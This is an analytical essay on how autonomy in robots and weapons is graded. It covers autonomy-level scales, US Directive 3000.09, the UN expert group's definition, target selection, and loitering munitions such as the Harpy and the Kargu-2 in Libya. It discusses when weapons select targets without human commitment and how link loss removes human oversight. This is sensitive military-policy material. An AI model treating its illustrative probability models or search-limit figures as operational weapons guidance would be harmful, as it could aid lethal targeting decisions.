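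The limits on contact reflect a sensible worry that a mistake while lifting someone does immediate harm. But Eide and Holt base them on a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which is weak evidence about how often unsupervised lifting goes wrong. They also overlook link loss when they write that a teleoperated robot can cause harm only when its operator does. If the link drops while a robot is helping someone out of a chair, the robot will hold on, lower the person or let go without the operator choosing which.

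Eide and Holt's numerical thresholds have a similar weakness. To move from provisional to full permission at A3 in an institution, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Over 400 hours, that allows one intervention. A robot that needed help twice as often as the limit would average two, but it would still have about a 41% chance of passing if interventions came at random. Eide and Holt call the thresholds proposals that should be revised using deployment data. The scheme, which also requires logs and automatic demotion, is a draft from their company, Wybe Labs, and has not been adopted as a standard.

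### One drone on three scales

An operator flies a hypothetical armed drone by hand, watching live video, and marks a vehicle as the target. The drone then steers itself to the vehicle. The operator can cancel the attack while the link works, but if the link fails after the target is marked, the drone continues the attack. The grades below do not count the stabilisation that nearly every small drone performs throughout its flight.

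The drone's level on the ten-level scale depends on which decision one grades. Target selection stays at Level 1 because the operator chooses the target without help. Steering starts at Level 1 and jumps to Level 7 once the operator marks the target, because the computer then makes each correction and shows it on the operator's screen. If the link then fails, the drone can no longer inform anyone, so Level 10 best describes its steering, even though its software has not changed.

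SAE designed its levels for cars, but the roles they define also apply to the drone. Under manual control, the drone is at Level 0. After the marking, it handles steering and speed while the operator is still responsible for noticing a bystander and cancelling, which is Level 2. Once the link fails, none of the levels describes it well, because the operator cannot watch and the drone does not look out for bystanders, whereas a Level 3 system would have to look out for pedestrians.

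An ALFUS score also depends on the environment. As an invented example, suppose a drone is scored from 0 to 10 on each of three axes, weighted equally for simplicity. Its mission scores 2 because it only has to follow one marked object, and its independence rises from 1 to 8 when the object is marked. The difficulty of the environment scores 3 in an open field and 8 in a town, so the same drone gets a higher overall score in the town.

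| Scale | Flown by hand | Self-steering, link working |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, choice of target | 1 | 1 |
| Ten levels, steering | 1 | 7 |
| SAE, by analogy | 0 | 2 |
| ALFUS, open field | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| ALFUS, town | 3.7 | 6.0 |

A manufacturer could rate this drone Level 1 and a critic could rate it Level 7, and both would be using the ten-level scale correctly. The manufacturer would be rating who chose the target, while the critic would be rating who steers. Under US policy, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon because it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A person standing near the marked vehicle would care more about whether anyone can still cancel the attack, which none of the numbers in the table shows.

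### The case against single-number levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The Board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supported the recommendation and added other objections. The Board's report prompted the article and cites earlier work by David Woods, one of the article's four authors, so the two sources are not independent. But most of their premises can be checked separately.

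One premise is that a machine performs several functions at once, with a person controlling some and a computer controlling others. A machine can therefore be at several levels at the same moment. For example, the hypothetical drone's target choice is at Level 1 and its steering is at Level 7. The Board adds that the division between person and computer changes during a mission. A single level therefore cannot describe a whole machine over a whole mission, but it could still describe one function at one time, and SAE already ties its levels to the feature in use.

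Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that the levels form a consistent order. They distinguish *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to manage without help, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom. They could have done more by themselves, but NASA's engineers managed them closely because the consequences of a failure would have been too serious. A machine with more freedom than ability is the dangerous case, and a single ranking cannot show whether it is more autonomous than the rovers. ARC partly avoids this problem by grading freedom and calling for separate evidence of ability.

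Another objection is that autonomy depends on context. A household thermostat works by itself indoors but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. ALFUS accounts for this by grading the environment, but a machine's score then changes when it moves from a field to a town.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that levels lead to bad designs. According to the Board, Sheridan's levels were meant to describe how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment, but military planners turned them into a series of goals for developers. The Board says this drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator, and blames it for brittle systems that needed extra staff. That may well be right, but the Board also reports that the military rushed uncrewed systems into combat with too little training and support, which could have caused the same problems. The Board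 does not compare programmes that used levels with those that did not.

Levels may also predict operators' behavior poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with David Kaber that existing models may not describe operators in complex systems and that the models' predictions are often disappointing. They have the same doubt about models that divide a machine into functions and grade the automation of each one separately.

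### What regulators and buyers need

Regulators need dividing lines to decide whether a vehicle requires a licensed driver, and buyers need them to reject a product that falls short of the contract. SAE International lists answering questions of scope in laws and regulations as one purpose of its levels, and *Autonomy levels* notes that different rules might apply at different levels. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits J3016 with giving engineers a common vocabulary, which later grew to cover remote assistance.

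This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds, but the Board mainly objected to using levels as a guide for designers. A threshold also does not require numbered levels. The most useful distinction in J3016 is between vehicles that rely on a person for fallback and vehicles that do not, and a legislature could write that test directly into law without mentioning Levels 3 and 4.

The alternative to a single number is a profile, which records who or what performs each function in each phase of the job, with and without a working link. Here is a short profile for the hypothetical drone, assuming it lands by default if it loses the link before the marking.

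| Function | By hand, link working | By hand, link lost | Self-steering, link working | Self-steering, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Operator | Nobody; no attack | Operator, already done | Operator, already done |
| Steering | Operator | Drone, to land | Drone | Drone, to the target |
| Watching for bystanders | Operator | Nobody | Operator | Nobody |
| Cancelling the attack | Operator | Not needed | Operator | Nobody |

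The last column shows that the drone can complete an attack while nobody watches for bystanders and nobody can cancel, which the numbers don't show. A regulator could base a threshold on this, for example by requiring that someone or something be able to stop an attack in every phase and link state. The drone would fail that requirement, but its manufacturer could argue that it passed a rule that only banned weapons above SAE's Level 2.

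The profile also meets the objection that functions and phases differ, because it lists them separately. The Board's own replacement for levels goes further, covering which tasks fall to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how that division changes over a mission, and what a design gives up for each gain. That suits a designer better than a regulator, who needs something short enough to check. Even a modest profile of five functions, three phases and two link states has 30 entries, so a regulator would have to pick the few that matter most and attach rules to those, leaving the rest as description.

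A profile can still mislead. An entry that names the operator does not show whether the operator has enough time or information to do the job, so a threshold for cancelling an attack also needs a limit in seconds. Nor does it show how well the person and the machine work together, and Bradshaw and colleagues consider teamwork the next capability such machines need. An entry can also hide how the operator and the software share a single function. If the drone's software outlines three vehicles on the screen and the operator taps one, "operator" does not fully describe who chose the target. The ten-level scale would put this choice at Level 3, because the software has narrowed the options to a few. The operator may never have seen a fourth vehicle that the software left out.

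## Target selection as the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A missile with an advanced seeker is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the ship that a person picked, while a much simpler gun is autonomous if it opens fire by itself on any fast object that approaches. Under the directive, an operator who taps one of three vehicles outlined by software has selected the target, even if the software left out a fourth.

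### The three categories

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning they are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. In the directive, operator supervision is a feature of certain autonomous weapons, although many accounts present it as a halfway stage between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems.

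| Category | Who selects the target | Does the definition require a way to stop an attack? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | No | Not needed if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon | Yes | Needed, except for certain defensive or non-lethal uses |
| Other autonomous | Weapon | No | Needed, except for certain non-lethal uses |

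Because a weapon's category depends on whether a human or the machine selects the target, it does not show whether anyone can still call off an attack. If a drone loses its link and flies on to a vehicle its operator had already selected, it is semi-autonomous even though nobody can stop it. An air-defence battery that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator can abort the attack at any time.

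The classification matters in practice mainly because an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

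Operator-supervised weapons that target only equipment, not people, are exempt from this review when they defend uncrewed vehicles, or when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the directive's natural meaning is that the US military currently authorises no offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That goes further than the text, which sets out how officials can approve such weapons but does not list which, if any, they have approved.

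### Why a model of tank is not a target group

An operator can select a group of targets instead of a single one, but the group must be specific. The 2023 revision added a definition of *specific target group*, which is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. Neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, qualifies.

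Without this limit, an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model and send a weapon to search a whole region for them. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous, even though the operator had never seen any of the tanks it destroyed.

The law of armed conflict supports a similar line. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object under attack, not its category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

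A person can verify a particular launcher before the attack if the operator has already chosen it as the target, but not if the weapon will find it later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that operators must complete this verification before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari concludes that they can't, because part of the duty remains until the weapon has found an individual target, and by then perhaps only the weapon can carry out that part.

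### What "select" means

Suppose a drone is monitoring a road. Its software *detects* an object against the background, *classifies* it as a tank by comparing it with a stored profile, and *nominates* it for attack. A person or a machine then *commits* to attacking it. Any of these steps might count as selecting the target.

The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The rest of the directive shows that this means committing to a particular target rather than classifying it. Under US policy, everything before that commitment can be automatic. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify potential targets and point them out to an operator. It may also rank the targets the operator has selected and choose when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select.

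Military doctrine describes target selection as a series of steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff place possible targets on a candidate list. They check the intelligence about each one and whether it is a lawful target, then move those that pass to another list. Commanders rank and approve targets for attack, and the crew must positively identify the target before striking. Sari concludes that selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates, with no single moment of choice. By that account, software that outlines three vehicles and omits a fourth has done part of the selecting. People also do part of the selecting for an autonomous weapon when they decide what kinds of object it should look for.

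The meaning given to "select" can change how a government classifies an existing weapon. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement. In 2018 the United Kingdom told a UN meeting that such systems can detect a target from parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by their own reasoning. Under the US wording, the gun selects each missile it shoots at, because the controller has specified only a type of threat.

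A broad definition of "target selection" better matches how armed forces find targets, but it cannot separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by itself, because people and machines both contribute to almost every attack. It also needs a rule about which contribution must come from a person. The US rule is that a person must commit to the particular target. This is a reasonable choice because it identifies a decision that someone can be responsible for. But like the term "in the loop", it sets no minimum for how carefully the person must examine the target.

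### Four cases

#### A missile that locks on after launch

Some missiles cannot detect their target when they leave the aircraft. They fly to where it should be, switch on a seeker and home in on what it detects. The directive's classification of these missiles depends partly on how crews use them. A missile is semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will encounter only targets the operator has selected.

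An illustrative calculation shows how much the crew's timing can matter. Suppose the selected vehicle drives at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. Other vehicles that the seeker would accept are scattered at random, with an average of one in every 100 square kilometres. The chance that none of them is in the area where the selected vehicle could be is then:

**chance = e^(−density × area)**

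| Time since the last sighting | Distance the vehicle may have moved | Area to search | Chance that the area holds no other acceptable vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 4% |

After two minutes, the operator can fairly be said to have selected the vehicle the missile will hit. After 20 minutes, the operator has in effect chosen a type of vehicle and a search area. Sari likewise notes that the missile comes close to being an autonomous weapon if crews let its seeker target any member of a class within a search area. The directive does not define where the change occurs. It requires crews to maximise the probability but sets no minimum, so a crew could follow the best available tactics and still have a low probability.

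#### A drone that holds a marked part of the image

An operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone steers to keep that part of the image in view until it strikes. This is semi-autonomous because the drone provides terminal guidance onto a target that a person selected. The software may not recognise the marked patch as a vehicle, but the category would be the same if it could identify the exact model. It would also be the same if the operator had mistaken an ambulance for an army lorry, because the category depends only on who chose the target.

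But the operator marks part of an image, which is not quite the same as choosing an object. If another vehicle drives in front of the marked one and the drone follows it, the drone will hit something nobody chose. The directive calls this an *unintended engagement*, meaning the use of force against an object that operators did not mean to target. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous despite this failure.

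#### A drone that loses the vehicle and finds a similar one

The marked lorry now passes under some trees. The drone loses sight of it, searches, and attacks a similar lorry that comes out on the other side. The attack could look the same on film whether the drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous, because the difference depends on what its designers intended. If they meant it to resume only on the original lorry, it is a semi-autonomous weapon that made a mistake. If they meant it to accept any similar lorry, it is autonomous, because it chose a new target by itself.

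Sari distinguishes recognising one intended target from matching an object to a stored profile. A drone that compares only general appearance is matching to a profile, even if its manufacturer calls the function "reacquisition". If an operator selects one of five identical lorries and the drone loses sight of them under trees, it has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one when they emerge. If the operator had selected the whole convoy, the drone could pick any of the five, because all of them would belong to a specific target group.

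If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no numerical threshold for how sure a drone must be that it has found the marked lorry. A drone that attacks without being able to tell the marked lorry from nearby vehicles should probably count as autonomous. Its designers could foresee that it would often attack a vehicle nobody had selected, so their stated intention deserves little weight.

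#### A drone sent to attack any tank in a box

An operator draws a box on a map and sends a drone to destroy any tank inside it. The operator has chosen the type of target and the area, but the drone selects each tank it attacks. The drone is autonomous under the US definition, and Sari treats this as the typical case of autonomous target selection.

If the search box is small enough, the operator may be selecting the targets, rather than the drone. For example, if a scout has just seen three tanks in a field and the box covers only that field, the operator has arguably selected those three. This depends on whether the operator has particular tanks in mind and whether the drone is likely to find any others.

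Just Security describes a harder version. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original group, and it is uncertain whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Unless the drones can tell the formation's tanks from others, they are searching an area for a type of target, which the 2023 definition excludes.

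### The weight on "intended"

The US defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, and as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select its own targets, but is intended to engage only those an operator has selected, therefore fits both definitions.

The rules on senior review resolve most of this overlap because they depend on how a weapon is intended to function. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". This leaves some doubt about whether a weapon needs review if its software includes an autonomous mode that nobody plans to switch on.

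A weapon can change category without any change to its hardware. If a drone has a setting that makes it wait for an operator to confirm each target, it is semi-autonomous with the setting on and autonomous with it off. An order can have the same effect. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them as able to complete a mission with an operator only supervising, but their operators reportedly still decide whether to engage each target.

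There are good reasons to consider intention when classifying weapons. Almost any homing missile can lock on to the wrong object, so a test based only on what a weapon might do could classify ordinary guided missiles as autonomous. Many armed drones could also become autonomous after a software update, and it would make little sense to classify them by software that nobody has written.

Outsiders cannot see an intention, and a commander under pressure can change one quickly. The Department of Defense has two safeguards against this. Its acquisition guidance must require a written record, both before development and before fielding, of why a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review. Commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemptions without specific approval. These safeguards prohibit an unapproved change of category, but they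 do not make it physically difficult. A stricter test would classify a weapon by the most autonomous mode that its crew could switch on in the field, whatever its orders. The test would exclude modes that required new software, so it would not cover every drone that might one day be reprogrammed.

### The UN definition

Experts have debated how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The text issued by the expert group's chair on 5 June 2026 defines such a system as a combination of at least one weapon and other "functionally integrated" components, such as sensors and computers, that can together "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening.

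Much of the argument has been about whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or". In 2019 the group agreed on "identification, selection or engagement", which could cover a machine that performed only one of these functions. A draft from November 2024 used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, but restored it that December because some states considered identification a separate stage.

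States that want all three functions joined by "and" hope to keep existing weapons, such as fire-and-forget missiles, outside the definition. Their opponents fear that a person who approved every target without really looking could take a weapon outside it too. Sari would go back to "select and engage" and define "select" broadly enough to include identification, which Sari thinks would deal with this concern. It may not do so fully, because the June text also excludes a weapon when people determine the specific target, and a government could argue that careless approval does that.

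People disagree about what "identify" means in the definition. Sari finds at least five meanings in the debate: detecting an object, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, preparing that profile before launch, and judging that the object is a lawful target. A machine could do the first three while people did the other two, so two delegations could accept the same definition but expect it to cover different weapons.

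The June text is close to US policy on target groups. A weapon can still be autonomous even if people have decided on a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The wording differs from the US directive in two useful ways. It plainly covers targets chosen by planners at a headquarters, whereas the US definition mentions only an operator. The exclusion also depends on what people determined for the particular attack, rather than on what the weapon was generally intended to do, as in the US definition.

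| Case | US directive (2023) | UN expert group's text (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous if tactics keep other targets away from the seeker | Excluded if people determined the specific target |
| Drone that holds a marked part of the image | Semi-autonomous | Excluded |
| Drone that loses the vehicle and attacks a similar one | Semi-autonomous if it was meant to find the same vehicle; otherwise autonomous | Probably covered if the drone may accept another vehicle |
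| Drone sent to attack any tank in a box | Autonomous | Covered |

The definition has no legal force yet. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Delegates instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, beginning in 2027. States will then decide whether to make it binding.

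Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered-down. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the talks required consensus, so a majority was not enough.

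### The American revision

On 5 June 2026, a US presidential memorandum called NSPM-11 ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no news of a revised directive appears to have come out by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publicity. Either way, there are no newer public definitions to compare with those of 2023.

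CSIS wants the revision to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Military software can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets to many drones, and CSIS expects that it will soon select and engage targets without a human operator. If a command program selected a target and sent a simple drone to strike it, officials who looked only at the drone might overlook the autonomous part of the system. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs one.

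This closes a gap if officials read the directive as covering only the object that explodes, but they could read it more broadly. Sari notes that lawyers and armed forces generally take a weapon system to include the equipment it directly needs to work, and that its autonomous functions may be spread over several components. The UN text refers to "functionally integrated" components, so it would probably cover a command program that selected targets and sent drones to attack them. The US directive also defines an operator as a person, so a target selected by a program would not count as one selected by an operator.

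The proposal's scope is the other difficulty. Alongside its definition, CSIS writes that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only sorts intelligence or recommends targets to an analyst. Sari distinguishes such decision-support tools from weapons because at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force. This distinction is least convincing when the human only confirms what the software proposes. Even so, rules written for approving weapons may not suit a planning program. The legal scholar Yasmin Afina, whom Sari cites, considers the debate's focus on lethal autonomous weapons too narrow because other military uses of AI raise as many legal questions about targeting. She urges scholars to move beyond definitions.

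Just Security would keep the present categories but make them more precise. It recommends explaining how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, using cases like the scattered tanks, and stating which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. This is a smaller change than the one CSIS proposes, and it would help with weapons that armed forces already use. It would do little to solve the problem of intention, because a precise definition of a group does not stop a crew from switching a weapon to a mode that isn't limited to that group.

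A tighter definition could require the weapon to be able to distinguish members of the group from other objects of the same type. If the weapon cannot do this, the definition could limit how long after the last sighting the weapon may search and how far from the location of that sighting it may go. In the moving-vehicle example, a two-minute limit would keep the search to about three square kilometres.

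## Loitering munitions and limits set before launch

In principle, a person could control a weapon that has no communications link by deciding before launch where it may search, for how long and for what. A two-minute search limit, for example, still works after the link is lost. Loitering munitions are a hard test of this idea. They fly over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves in striking it, and some can search for hours. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, observe that an operator at launch may know what broad category of object the munition will attack without knowing where or when.

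### What limits can decide

Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier work by the ICRC and others, divide human control into three kinds. Designers can restrict the types of target a weapon can attack, commanders can restrict the area and duration of its search, and an operator can supervise it in flight, which is the only kind that needs a communications link.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. It can work without supervision. Its crew gives it an area and a set of radar frequencies, and it flies there, searches for a matching signal and dives at the source. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes its search. Bode and Watts quote the analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that the person launching it decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and time, but "the Harpy itself chooses the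 specific radar it targets".

Whether the crew has chosen a specific target depends on how narrowly it limits the search. A crew that sends a Harpy for 15 minutes to a valley with only one radar on the frequencies it targets knows which radar it will hit. If the Harpy is sent to search 100 square kilometres for several hours, the crew has chosen only a category of target and may never learn which radar was destroyed.

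A practical test is whether the people who set a munition's limits could list, before launch, everything that might fall within those limits during the flight. A crew could not do this if it launched the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", as IAI advertises that crews can.

Choosing a category of target may still be defensible. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older automatic defences were easier to control. Users knew roughly where the weapon would apply force and were close enough to notice changes and switch it off. They could also predict what would trigger it, because it fired only at simple targets such as incoming projectiles. The Harpy keeps only the simple target, which still helps because a transmitter on an air-defence frequency is nearly always military, while a lorry often isn't.

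Bode and Watts would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. Restricting the type of target would not be enough by itself, because a radar's signal does not show who is standing beside the radar.

A time limit is more dependable than an area limit, because a timer needs nothing from outside the weapon, while an area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position. If jamming also blocks satellite positioning, the munition could stray outside its permitted area.

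### Six weapons compared

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from public sources. All appeared to have some automated navigation, and makers or other sources said at least eight had software that recognises targets or objects. Most makers said that a person must approve each attack, but Bode and Watts could not verify how crews used the weapons in battle. They think the munitions may already have a latent ability to attack without approval. Just Security has since reported that Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition.

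Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell these weapons. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". Independent analysts describe it similarly, but Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, note that it is unclear whether any armed force has used such weapons in an autonomous mode.

IAI's Harop carries cameras, so an operator can see what it is about to hit. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) states that the munition itself finds and identifies targets over up to nine hours, but also that a person supervises the attack and can abort it. Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator can exercise control: setting the search area, redirecting the flight, inspecting the target before authorising an attack, and calling the attack off. The last three require a communications link, and the brochure does not mention what the Harop does if that link fails.

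The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade 600. The weapon's launch announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), said that a person had to confirm the target before arming it and could still cancel the attack afterwards. The company's page for a newer version, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, adds that this version detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself.

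Accounts differ on what the Switchblade does when it loses contact with its operator. Just Security reports that earlier versions could continue to pursue a selected target. But a participant in tests told AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that when crowded radio frequencies interrupted the link, the munition circled until the crew regained contact. These accounts could both be true if the weapon waits when it loses the link while searching, but continues once the operator has committed it to a target.

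Anduril says onboard software manages the final phase of an Altius attack after the operator orders the strike, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*. In Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*, the company claims to have demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" and target recognition.

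Operators usually guide Russia's Lancet by video. Bode and Watts found public references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They do not include the Lancet among the eight with recognition software, so it is unclear what its AI does.

| Weapon | Who searches | Who selects the target | Can the operator abort? | Without a link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
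| Harpy | Weapon | Weapon | Not when used as fire-and-forget | Searches and attacks | Maker; independent analysts |
| Harop | Weapon and operator | Operator | Yes | Not stated | Maker |
| Switchblade 600 | Operator, with software in the newer version | Operator | Yes | Circled in tests; may pursue a target already selected | Maker; test participant; Just Security |
| Altius | Weapon and operator | Operator | Before ordering the strike; unclear afterwards | Not stated | Maker |
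| Lancet | Mainly operator | Operator, as far as is known | Unclear | Unclear | Independent researchers |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Operator, according to its maker | Unclear | Disputed | Maker; UN panel |

The evidence is thinnest on what a loitering munition does when it loses its link to the operator. Makers describe in some detail what the operator can do while the link works, which is what a buyer worried about the law would ask about, but they say much less about what happens when it fails.

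### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, based in Tripoli, was at war with forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey backed the government with frigates, jamming equipment, armed drones and the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. On 27 March the government announced an offensive, and Haftar's forces in the west eventually retreated.

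The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring an arms embargo, covered the Kargu-2's use in one paragraph of a 548-page report. The panel reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

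Journalists picked up the paragraph in late May 2021, more than two months after the report's date. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that nobody knew whether the attack had killed any soldiers, but that the experts implied it probably had. KPBS (2021) said "fire, forget and find" meant that a weapon can guide itself once fired, which is also true of many ordinary missiles. According to Bode and Watts, the media presented the incident as the first time a loitering munition had autonomously attacked soldiers.

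The paragraph establishes much less than that. Its "or" leaves unclear which weapon carried out any particular attack, so remotely piloted Bayraktar drones could have carried out all of them. The sentence about programming describes what the munitions could do but does not report that any of them did it.

A weapon that needs no link does not necessarily choose its own target. In a 2018 video, STM advertised that the Kargu-2 could attack coordinates entered by its operator without further attention, which means the operator would select the target. The panel's use of the word "find" suggests that it meant something more, but it did not explain what in that paragraph.

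The panel also gives no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack. Bode and Watts put the incident in March 2020, but the panel says only that the attacks came after the announcement of 27 March. In its list of embargo violations, the panel says it identified the weapon on 27 May. The same list includes a Harpy, identified on 6 April, which received far less attention even though its maker openly calls it autonomous.

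It is equally uncertain whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Bode and Watts think the report implies that people came to harm, partly because it mentions "significant casualties". But in the panel's text, that phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to describe the loss of those systems. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy, was more careful than most press coverage. It described a "possible use" of autonomous weapons and noted that the panel did not say for certain that they had killed people.

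STM denied the story in June 2021, when its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Before the report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and algorithms that learn from data. Afterwards, STM wrote in its brochures that only navigation was autonomous and that an operator performs every strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording rather than the weapon.

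Neither version is strong evidence, since the company had a reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when selling it and to play it down when accused. The panel's report supports the claim that Turkey supplied a munition the panel believed could attack without a link to its operator, but it does not show that a machine chose and killed a person in Libya.

### How small errors add up

A munition that searches for its own target also has to reject everything else it sees. Suppose it meets N objects that are not targets and mistakes each one for a target with probability f. It judges one object correctly with probability 1 − f and all of them correctly with probability (1 − f)^N, so:

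**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − f)^N**

If N is 40 and f is 0.01, the chance is about 33%, so a munition that classifies 99% of non-targets correctly would still make a mistake on roughly one flight in three. To keep the risk below 5%, it could meet no more than five non-targets per flight, or its error rate would have to fall to about one in 800 if it still met 40.

The search area and flight time affect the risk through N. Some non-targets are in the area when the search begins, and others enter later:

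**N = density × area + arrivals per hour × hours**

For illustration, suppose every five square kilometres contains one vehicle that the software might confuse with a target. A square ten kilometres across contains 20 of them at the start. If ten more arrive each hour, N reaches 40 after two hours. A square five kilometres across starts with five and, because its boundary is half as long, gains about five an hour. The table assumes that the munition examines every vehicle and that f is 0.01.

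| Search time | 25 km² | 100 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | N = 10; 10% | N = 30; 26% |
| 2 hours | N = 15; 14% | N = 40; 33% |
| 9 hours | N = 50; 39% | N = 110; 67% |

Bode and Watts cite the campaign group Article 36, which argues that a weapon becomes less predictable when it covers a larger area and flies for longer. The model shows how quickly predictability can fall. It also shows that a small area offers limited protection if the munition can wait there all day while traffic passes through.

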